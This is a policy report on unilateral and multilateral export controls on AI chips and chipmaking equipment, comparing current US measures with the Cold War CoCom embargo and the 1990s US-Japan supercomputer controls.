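# Unilateral and Multilateral Export Controls on AI Hardware: When Allies Agree and What Acting Alone Costs

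## AI hardware supply and the rules that control its export

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have mostly applied them to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States now also applies them to AI hardware, which includes the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models and the equipment used to make those chips. China is the main target. American officials argue that advanced chips strengthen the Chinese armed forces and help Chinese AI developers catch up with American ones.

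No country makes AI hardware alone, and several of the suppliers are American allies. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany supply machines or machine parts that American companies do not make, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced processors and memory. The United States can restrict its own exporters and leave the allies free to sell. It can persuade allied governments to adopt matching rules, or it can apply American law directly to allied companies. The costs of each option, and who bears them, depend first on which countries make which products.

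### From design to data centre

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI processors and leave the manufacturing to others. Chip designers use specialised software and license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core intellectual property. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports, using data from around 2021, that American firms held 96% of the market for design software and 52% of the market for core intellectual property. Arm, a British-based company under Japanese ownership, held another 43% of the core intellectual property market. Lin doubts that the American lead gives lasting control, since software and designs cross borders far more easily than machines do. China's Huawei already designs its own AI chips.

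The designer sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market at more than 78%, most of it held by one company, TSMC. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance, but nobody seriously disputes TSMC's lead. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the supply of this memory. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, joins the processor and memory into one unit. Manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese, build the units into servers, and the largest buyers are American cloud companies, which install them in data centres. The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times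 or more on the way to the customer, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### The machines that make the chips

Chip factories, or fabs, buy most of their equipment from five companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated the five and, in its 2025 report *Selling the Forges of the Future*, put their combined share of world sales at 80–85%. ASML is the largest. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* gives its revenue as $27.5 billion in a market of $136.2 billion.

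Chips are made on a disc of silicon called a wafer, which goes through the same few operations repeatedly. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it, and an etching tool carves the pattern into the film. Inspection tools check for defects and measure whether the layers line up. The process takes more than 700 steps over three months, according to the industry analyst Castellano (2026) in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has calculated each country's share of world sales of deposition, lithography and etching tools, and Castellano provides figures for inspection tools.

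| Tool | Leading suppliers' share of world sales | Year and source |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024, CSET |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024, CSET |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024, CSET |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (United States) 73.8%, Applied Materials (United States) 9.8% | 2025, Castellano |

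The inspection figure is the least certain. The Henry Fund (2026), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts KLA's share nearer 60%, which still gives one American firm most of the market. Market share is also only a rough guide to whether one supplier could replace another. Chinese firms sell 7% of all deposition tools but, by CSET's count, less than 1% of those that deposit film one atomic layer at a time, which the most advanced chips need.

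The United States depends on others most for lithography. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official who favours tighter controls, describes how they work. A laser fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning each into a tiny plasma that emits EUV light, and a series of mirrors guides the light to the wafer. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of those mirrors. ASML has told investors that without Zeiss it would in effect have no business.

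The second most advanced kind of lithography machine, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), sends light of a longer wavelength than EUV through lenses and a film of water. ASML makes about nine in ten of these machines and Nikon, in Japan, makes the rest. A fab can print finer lines than the optics allow in a single pass by exposing the same layer several times and etching in between, which is called multi-patterning. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses multi-patterning to make chips at the 7-nanometre "node" without EUV. (A node is the industry's label for a generation of chips, and a smaller number means finer circuits.) The extra passes require more tools. Castellano (2026), in *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions*, estimates that a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month needs 125 etching machines at 28 nanometres and 350 at 7. Selling a Dutch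 lithography machine to China therefore also brings orders for American and Japanese equipment, and a Dutch refusal to sell reduces those suppliers' sales.

China is both the target of the controls and the toolmakers' biggest customer. The House Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue. China's own toolmakers are still small, though Castellano puts their share of the world market at 6.5% in 2025, up from 1.2% in 2021. The change is larger inside Chinese fabs. *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*, from Tom's Hardware, puts domestic tools at roughly 35% of the equipment there in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, but none of those tools was an EUV machine.

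### Lists, licences and denials

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export rules for dual-use goods. It maintains the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology and gives each entry a code and a technical description. An exporter checks whether its product fits an entry and whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country. If a licence is required, the exporter applies for one, and BIS considers the buyer, the country and the intended use.

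Whether an export licence is granted depends on the licensing policy. BIS may judge applications case by case or apply a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there is a strong reason to approve. CSIS describes the second policy as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban. Two countries with identical control lists can therefore restrict exports very differently, and outsiders may be unable to tell. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* points out that the Dutch government could switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

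Other controls depend on the buyer. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on the American Entity List, including Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. A listed company can get around this by setting up another company that is not on the list. McGuire describes unlisted fabs affiliated with Huawei across the street from listed ones.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, regardless of which control list the item is on. The American rules of October 2022 required a licence for any American tool bound for a Chinese plant that made advanced chips, which for processors meant 16 nanometres or finer. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, whose 14-nanometre plants faced a presumption of denial for every kind of tool. Its 28-nanometre plants could still buy general-purpose equipment, but not machines used only for advanced chips. An end-use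 control restricts less trade than a countrywide ban, but it requires the exporter to know what each plant makes.

BIS also limits what Americans may do abroad. Under the same 2022 rules, American citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if every item involved is foreign and otherwise uncontrolled. The requirement covers maintenance, spare parts and software updates for machines already in a customer's factory. McGuire reports that American toolmakers stopped maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs as a result, while allied firms largely continued. He thinks China probably could not keep its immersion machines running without ASML's help.

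Allied governments have fewer export control powers than the United States. CSIS found that the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could all add chips and chipmaking equipment to their national control lists on their own authority, but that their other powers were more limited. Japan's list of restricted buyers, for instance, covered only organisations with links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Washington treats help with advanced chipmaking as a weapons-related service, but no ally did. Still, CSIS concluded that a lack of legal powers could not fully explain why allies had moved more slowly than the United States. The Dutch and Japanese governments eventually acted under laws they already had.

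### How American law reaches foreign goods

An export control that covers only goods leaving a country gives companies a reason to produce those goods abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, and Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. The United States addresses this problem with extraterritorial controls, which restrict exports by companies in other countries. US law applies two separate tests to foreign-made products.

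One test measures American content. BIS sets out the arithmetic:

share of controlled American content = (value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made item) × 100

The de minimis test does not bring a product under American rules if the product's share of controlled American content is at or below a set threshold, which is 25% for most destinations, including China. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as American parts that would themselves need a licence, or a formal exception from one, to go to the product's final destination. The threshold is zero for some goods, including certain high-performance computers that contain controlled American chips, according to BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*.

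Suppose a toolmaker in an allied country sells a Chinese fab an etching machine for $10 million, of which $1.5 million, or 15%, is controlled American parts. Under a 25% threshold, American rules don't cover the machine, and the toolmaker can ship it without a US license. Under a zero threshold, the rules cover any machine with even one controlled American valve, including this one. The toolmaker might respond by replacing all $1.5 million of American parts with Japanese or German ones, so that the rules don't cover the machine even under a zero threshold. The fab would still get its machine, but the American parts makers would lose the business. Removing American parts or technology from a product so that American rules no longer cover it is called design-out.

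The foreign direct product rule instead depends on how an item was made, regardless of its share of American parts. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item comes under American jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major piece of a plant's equipment, that is itself such a product. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment that contains a chip made with American tools. The $10 million etching machine has a control unit with chips that a foundry made using American deposition or inspection equipment, so the machine is under American jurisdiction whether its American content is 15% or zero. McGuire argues that a company could escape the rule only by removing American technology from the entire chip supply chain, which he calls effectively impossible.

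In practice, the rule is used less widely than its wording allows. It had eleven versions by October 2026, according to the consultancy Timewell (2026), and each applies only to specified products, destinations or buyers. The versions for chipmaking equipment exempt goods from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. So if the toolmaker in the example is Dutch or Japanese, whether it can export the machine depends on its own government's rules.

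### Acting alone and acting together

A unilateral control is an export restriction that one country imposes without matching rules in other supplier countries. Its usual weakness is backfill, in which foreign competitors make the sales that the control forbids to domestic firms. Backfill can also come from companies that don't yet make the product. CSIS explains that before 2022, Dutch and Japanese firms had little reason to spend billions of dollars developing tools in categories that American companies dominated. An American withdrawal from China would have offered them a large market without American competition, and perhaps a base for challenging American firms elsewhere. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

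A multilateral control avoids this because all or nearly all supplier countries agree on the restriction and each enforces it under its own law. In a plurilateral control, only a few like-minded supplier countries adopt the restriction in parallel, outside any formal regime. Where only three or four countries make a machine, a plurilateral control can stop nearly as many sales as a multilateral one.

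The formal regime for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and replaced the West's Cold War embargo committee. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They add items to a common list by consensus, usually once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years even in good conditions. Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. Even when members agree to list an item, each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so one may approve what another refuses. The founding document states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a control aimed at China by name. Members may restrict more than the common list requires, and some like-minded governments now informally coordinate additions to their national lists, an approach CSIS calls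 "Wassenaar minus one".

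## The Cold War embargo committee, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is the main historical example of a multilateral technology control. Its members agreed on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, and each government enforced the agreement under its own law. CoCom lasted more than forty years, although its members argued about the controls for most of that time.

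### An embargo without a treaty

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined later that year, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to seventeen. Sweden and Switzerland, neutral countries that made some of the same goods, did not join but cooperated informally.

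*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a report to Congress, described the committee, CoCom, as a gentlemen's agreement that the members had probably never written down. No treaty obliged a government to attend meetings or follow decisions. The members kept the proceedings secret, which spared them from defending the embargo at home. West German officials thought CoCom would collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) put CoCom's permanent staff at about a dozen people and its annual budget at roughly $500,000.

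CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most of the disputes were about the industrial list, which covered dual-use products such as machine tools and computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these products. They could sell others up to a fixed quantity, or if they reported the sale and monitored how the buyer used the product. Any change to the lists required unanimous agreement.

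A company that wanted to sell an embargoed product applied to its own government, which could take the request to the committee's weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the request, but members rarely did. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. American companies were also the biggest users of the procedure, receiving about half of the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1975, largely because they led the world in computers. European officials complained that the United States demanded the strictest embargo while asking for the most exemptions.

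CoCom had no power to punish violations. Members could require documents showing that a product had reached the declared buyer, but prosecution was up to each government. A government could also avoid a refusal by not submitting a sale to CoCom. Wrubel gives the example of Cyril Bath, an American company that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because a French company was already selling similar presses there. CoCom still rejected the request because France had never admitted to the sales, so Cyril Bath lost the order even though the Soviet Union got its presses.

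### What held the members together

American aid mattered most at the start. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to communist states. The United States never carried out the threat, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether that was because allies complied or because American officials wanted to avoid a confrontation. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade with Eastern Europe had grown to nearly $2.5 billion.

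CoCom outlived the aid by almost four decades, so the aid cannot fully explain why members kept cooperating. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points to a shared military threat. The members belonged to alliances organised against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the danger of war. The embargo also cost them little, because trade with the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies was at most 10% of their overall trade. For the larger European countries, the share was 2–6%, according to Wrubel.

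Some members had their own reasons to stay. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the CoCom list gave Japan an excuse to refuse when the Soviet Union or China asked for sensitive goods. Some West German officials valued the committee because they thought Japan would otherwise be less careful about what it sold to Eastern Europe.

The United States also compromised. *Economic Containment* (Mastanduno, 1992), which the 2025 article draws on, traces how the members negotiated their common controls. The number of embargoed industrial items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 after European governments pressed for cuts. Lind and Mastanduno write that Washington generally accepted its allies' preference for a short list in the late 1950s and the 1960s, and negotiated with them over enforcement. They judge that CoCom worked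 reasonably well in the 1960s.

The United States kept a longer list than CoCom's for its own exporters. According to Wrubel, its Commodity Control List had 214 categories in the late 1980s, of which 124 matched CoCom's. The other 90 were unilateral controls, which left European and Japanese companies free to make sales that American companies could not.

### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

West Germany learned early that it could lose business by supporting an American embargo that other allies ignored. In 1962 the United States asked its allies to stop selling large-diameter steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It took the request to NATO because it expected Britain to refuse in CoCom. The West German government made three steel companies abandon contracts worth $28 million, but Britain, Italy, Japan and Sweden kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year. According to a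 newspaper account reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982), Soviet factories had made no pipe of the required size in 1961 but were producing 600,000 tons a year by 1965.

Twenty years later the dispute was over a pipeline more than 3,000 miles long that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Its compressor stations needed turbines designed by General Electric. AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy held licences to build them. General Electric planned to supply the rotors, the turbines' spinning core, for $175 million.

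On 30 December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the pipeline. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying rotors, but the European companies could still buy them from Alsthom-Atlantique, a French licensee that could make them itself. On 18 June 1982 Reagan blocked this route by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences. The legal basis was a clause in those licences requiring holders to follow American export rules. The extended ban covered contracts the Europeans had already signed.

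Supporters of the ban had reasons other than Poland. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) argued that the Soviet economy was highly vulnerable to Western trade sanctions and that Europe risked becoming dependent on Soviet energy. American officials expected the ban to delay the pipeline by one to three years. Opponents in the State and Treasury departments thought it would alienate allies without doing the Soviet Union much harm.

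The immediate issue for European governments was jobs. Another briefing from the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that Soviet pipeline orders might total $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, enough to decide whether some industries prospered or went into recession. AEG-Kanis had a $265 million contract, without which its parent company might go bankrupt. Unemployment was close to 20% in Clydebank, the Scottish town where John Brown built its turbines.

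The British government used a 1980 law that let it forbid companies to obey foreign trade rules. On 2 August the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, told the House of Lords that he had ordered John Brown and three other companies not to comply with the American embargo. He called the embargo "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982) and complained that the United States was still selling the Soviet Union large amounts of grain while its allies bore the cost of the sanctions. The French government ordered companies to deliver, and the West German chancellor formally asked them to do so, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire*.

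Dresser France, a French subsidiary of a Texas company, was now under orders from France to ship its compressors and from the United States not to. Dresser went to court in Washington on 23 August to block American penalties, but a judge cleared the way for them, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* reported. When the compressors left for the Soviet port of Riga, the Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from all American goods, services and technology. It did the same to Creusot-Loire, a French contractor on the pipeline. About a week later the Treasury secretary called the penalties too sweeping and said they would apply only to oil and gas equipment. The Commerce Department also issued orders against companies in Italy, West Germany and Britain.

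Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods and to coordinate their export credits. France denied joining any such agreement. The pipeline began delivering gas in 1984. The United States could punish European companies under American law, but it could not make them comply once their own governments had ordered them to deliver.

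### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the pipeline dispute, allied governments openly rejected an American rule they had never accepted. The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair arose when two CoCom members failed to enforce a rule that all members had accepted.

The Soviet navy had learned from an American spy ring that the United States was tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. Quieter propellers required more precise milling machines. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in the Toshiba Machine Company, and a large trading house, C. Itoh, handled the export. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, agreed to supply the computers to control the machines.

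King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million, each two storeys high and weighing more than 220 tonnes. They could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, and CoCom prohibited the sale of machines with three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had two axes and were for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for this simpler model. Both governments granted licences, and the machines went to a Leningrad shipyard. In 1983, Toshiba Machine also sold four smaller propeller-milling machines, disguised as drilling machines.

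Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. Weak enforcement in one member country had thus given a company in another a commercial reason to break the rules.

Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said a Wako Koeki employee tried to extort money for his silence and wrote to CoCom in 1985 when nobody paid. American defence officials said they had pieced the case together themselves. The story became public in 1987, and that July members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

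The Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. King's College London puts the cost of the year-long ban at more than $100 million. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. The courts were more lenient, fining Toshiba just $15,000, according to Bown (2023) in *The Return of Export Controls*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager with giving false information and reviewed every Kongsberg export licence since 1970. It also proposed a tougher export control law and about 50% more licensing staff. Before the affair it had only six licensing officials, according to Wrubel.

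*Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) imposed American sanctions for three years. It barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg and the two subsidiaries involved, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, and banned imports from the subsidiaries. Imports from Toshiba itself remained legal, and officials could make exceptions for military equipment. Bown explains that Congress had to weaken the sanctions because the American armed forces used products from both groups, including Kongsberg's Penguin missile.

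Congress also authorised sanctions against foreign companies for future violations of CoCom's rules, and lawsuits to recover the cost of restoring American military readiness. Bown warns that this gave allies more reason to veto new listings, because listing a product would now expose their companies to American penalties. Nobody found out how serious this problem was, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the members disbanded CoCom in 1994. The much looser Wassenaar Arrangement followed two years later.

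The military damage from the sales is also uncertain. King's College London reports estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Soviet Union was making other improvements to its submarines at the time, and the higher figures came out during a political campaign to punish the companies.

### Did the embargo slow the Soviet Union?

The economist Philip Hanson gave the most cautious assessment. He concluded in a 1981 study, which Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

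That estimate is difficult to use because Mountain did not separate the effect of controls from that of faster American innovation, and he was judging a policy he had helped to run. The size of the lead was also in doubt. The Defense Department later calculated that the United States had been 10–12 years ahead in microelectronics in the mid-1970s, and that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had reduced this to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s.

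Evidence of smuggling and theft is also inconclusive. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. This shows that a lot of technology got past the embargo, but it is also what one would expect if the embargo had closed many legal routes and left the Soviet Union to rely on slower and riskier ones.

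CoCom's effect is hard to measure mainly because the Soviet economy would probably have fallen behind without any embargo, and there is no similar economy free of Western controls to compare it with. Installing unfamiliar equipment put Soviet factory managers at risk of missing their production quotas, and even legally imported technology often spread no further than the plant that bought it. Hanson describes managers at a chemical plant who made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning three times counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet system did more than CoCom to hold Soviet technology back.

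### How well the comparison with China holds

Lind and Mastanduno argue that three of CoCom's problems are returning in the controls on China: growing control lists, gaps in enforcement and disputes among allies. They expect all three to be worse this time.

They argue that lists grow because officials find it hard to separate civilian from military technology, presidents use export controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians gain by accusing each other of weakness. The United States has expanded its chip controls several times since 2022. CoCom's record supports the argument only in part. Its industrial list had 149 items in 1976, about half as many as in 1952. Item counts are a crude measure, since one entry can cover many products, but the Office of Technology Assessment also found an overall trend towards looser controls. Pressure for expansion came mainly from Washington,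 and the unanimity rule let allies resist it. Allies have no such veto over the American rules on China, so the lists may grow more easily now than they did under CoCom.

Chips are already getting past export controls. They are small enough to smuggle, and Chinese buyers have obtained them through shell companies. Chipmaking machines are much harder to hide, but the milling machines that reached Leningrad weighed 220 tonnes each and still went through customs with official licences, because nobody had checked the exporter's description. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg also sent engineers to install them. A large machine that needs specialists to set it up is easier to control only if the supplier's government monitors its sale and installation.

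China can also make better use of the technology it obtains than the Soviet Union could. Its companies compete in world markets and have become leaders in solar panels and batteries, partly by absorbing foreign technology, which Soviet factories rarely managed to do. Controls that leak as much as CoCom's did would therefore probably delay China less than they delayed the Soviet Union.

Today's controls differ from the Cold War embargo most in what the allies risk by cooperating. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. The suppliers also have no committee in which they all adopt a control at the same time. When the United States announces a rule before its partners do, Chinese companies can stockpile the partners' products in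 the meantime.

Today's controls have some advantages over the Cold War embargo. During the Cold War the United States pressed its allies to restrict goods such as steel pipe and personal computers, which many companies could make, so a single uncooperative supplier could undermine the restriction. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so one government's licensing decision can stop all sales. American technology is also harder to avoid now, because almost every chip factory uses American tools or design software. In 1982 Washington relied on licence clauses, and a French company could make the missing rotors. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the chip industry offers nearly ideal conditions for this kind of pressure, but they remain pessimistic because they expect Chinese companies to adapt over time and allied support to weaken.

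Lind and Mastanduno advise keeping the controls narrow and not creating a new CoCom. The specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed such a body in 2022, and it could in principle align national rules and improve enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno object that formal membership would force governments to choose publicly between the United States and China. Some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join, and Washington would then have to decide whether to impose sanctions on an ally.

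## Supercomputers and communications satellites: a shared control and a unilateral one

CoCom's computer controls applied only to sales to communist countries, so they did not cover countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and could have used a supercomputer to design nuclear weapons. In 1984 the United States made a separate arrangement to control these sales too with Japan, the only other major producer. When Congress tightened controls on communications satellites in 1999, the United States acted alone, and European companies were already making competing satellites.

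### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

American companies made almost all the world's supercomputers until Japanese firms began to compete with them in the early 1980s. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study funded by the Commerce Department, describes how the American and Japanese governments responded. For the first seven years, they coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name. A new model came under the arrangement if it could do more than 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with decimal points) a second. The Commerce Department published no rules and dealt informally with the few American manufacturers, who complained that its decisions were arbitrary and that Japan was easier on its own companies.

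In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Mtops measure a computer's maximum speed as calculated from its hardware. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, announced that the governments would consult each other before every sale to a country that posed a security or proliferation concern. They also hoped to bring in European countries whose companies were starting to make supercomputers.

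The safeguards depended on the destination. Sales between the United States and Japan needed none, and close allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements. Buyers in South Korea and Sweden needed a security plan, and buyers in a riskier group of countries also needed a certificate from their own government. The two governments would generally refuse sales to the most restricted group, which included Iran, and any sale they did allow would need every safeguard. Safeguards could include 24-hour surveillance, limits on who could use the machine, and software that recorded its activity for later review.

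Japan was the more cautious partner. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would accept only 1,500. Goodman and colleagues describe the outcome as negotiated, but *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), states that the United States loosened its controls unilaterally and Japan protested. The disagreement returned in 1995. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), a Yomiuri Shimbun article opposing the change, reports that a State Department memo proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted a higher threshold.

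The table combines figures from Goodman and colleagues and from McLoughlin and Fergusson. From 1996, the thresholds are those for the group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Some dates are when new limits were announced, months before they took effect.

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 million floating-point operations per second, roughly 100 Mtops |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops |
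| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 Mtops for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 Mtops for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops |

### When can governments still control computing power?

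The thresholds rose because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In early 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to raise the limit because her company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues tried to work out where the limit should be.

They argued that computer controls make sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skill to use those computers, and governments can keep the computers from reaching them. Each military task needs a minimum amount of computing power, which tends to fall as software improves, while the fastest computer that anyone can easily buy keeps getting faster. Once that computer can handle the task, export controls can no longer stop a hostile country from performing it. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 Mtops,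 about a quarter of the power of later mass-produced multiprocessor chips, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

The lowest sensible threshold is therefore the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control. To judge whether a computer could be controlled, Goodman and colleagues considered its power and size, how many units the manufacturer sold, how easily the owner could upgrade it, and whether it went through resellers. They assumed that control would last about two years after a model's launch. They put the lower limit at 4,000–5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They based the upper limit on military uses. Several, including the design of acoustic sensors, needed about 7,000 Mtops, and others, including military weather forecasting, needed 10,000 or more.

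The Clinton administration relied heavily on the Stanford study for its 1996 rules. These let exporters sell computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, but exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The study had not estimated the cost of controlling them, and it suggested that tracking might become difficult at anywhere from 200 machines to several thousand. It was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, but it examined only American military uses. Goodman told GAO that the government did not have good enough data on other countries.

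GAO also disputed that buyers could easily go elsewhere. It found three Japanese companies that competed with American manufacturers worldwide, and one German and one British company that sold mainly in Europe. Officials in all three countries said their controls were similar to American ones. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from the same month, added that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included China and Russia. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept in a global market.

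GAO and Goodman's Stanford group largely answered different questions. GAO asked whether China could buy a comparable computer from another country, and its evidence suggests that China mostly could not. The Stanford group asked whether the United States could keep track of its own companies' computers, and several cases support their doubts. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and Sun got it back in 1997. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations in 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. American inspectors could confirm where a computer was but usually not how it was being used, and China allowed no inspections until 1998.

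Technical change also supported the Stanford argument. By 1998 a personal computer with an ordinary Pentium II chip could reach 408 Mtops, twice the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000–12,000 Mtops. Buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before, and that it was increasingly hard to identify a military use that clearly met all three conditions.

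Still, the later increases went further than the evidence justified at the time. In January 2002 President Bush raised the threshold to 190,000 Mtops on the grounds that ten companies would soon be selling machines that powerful. GAO contacted the ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making them. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. The State Department cited clusters to defend the increase, but a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine.

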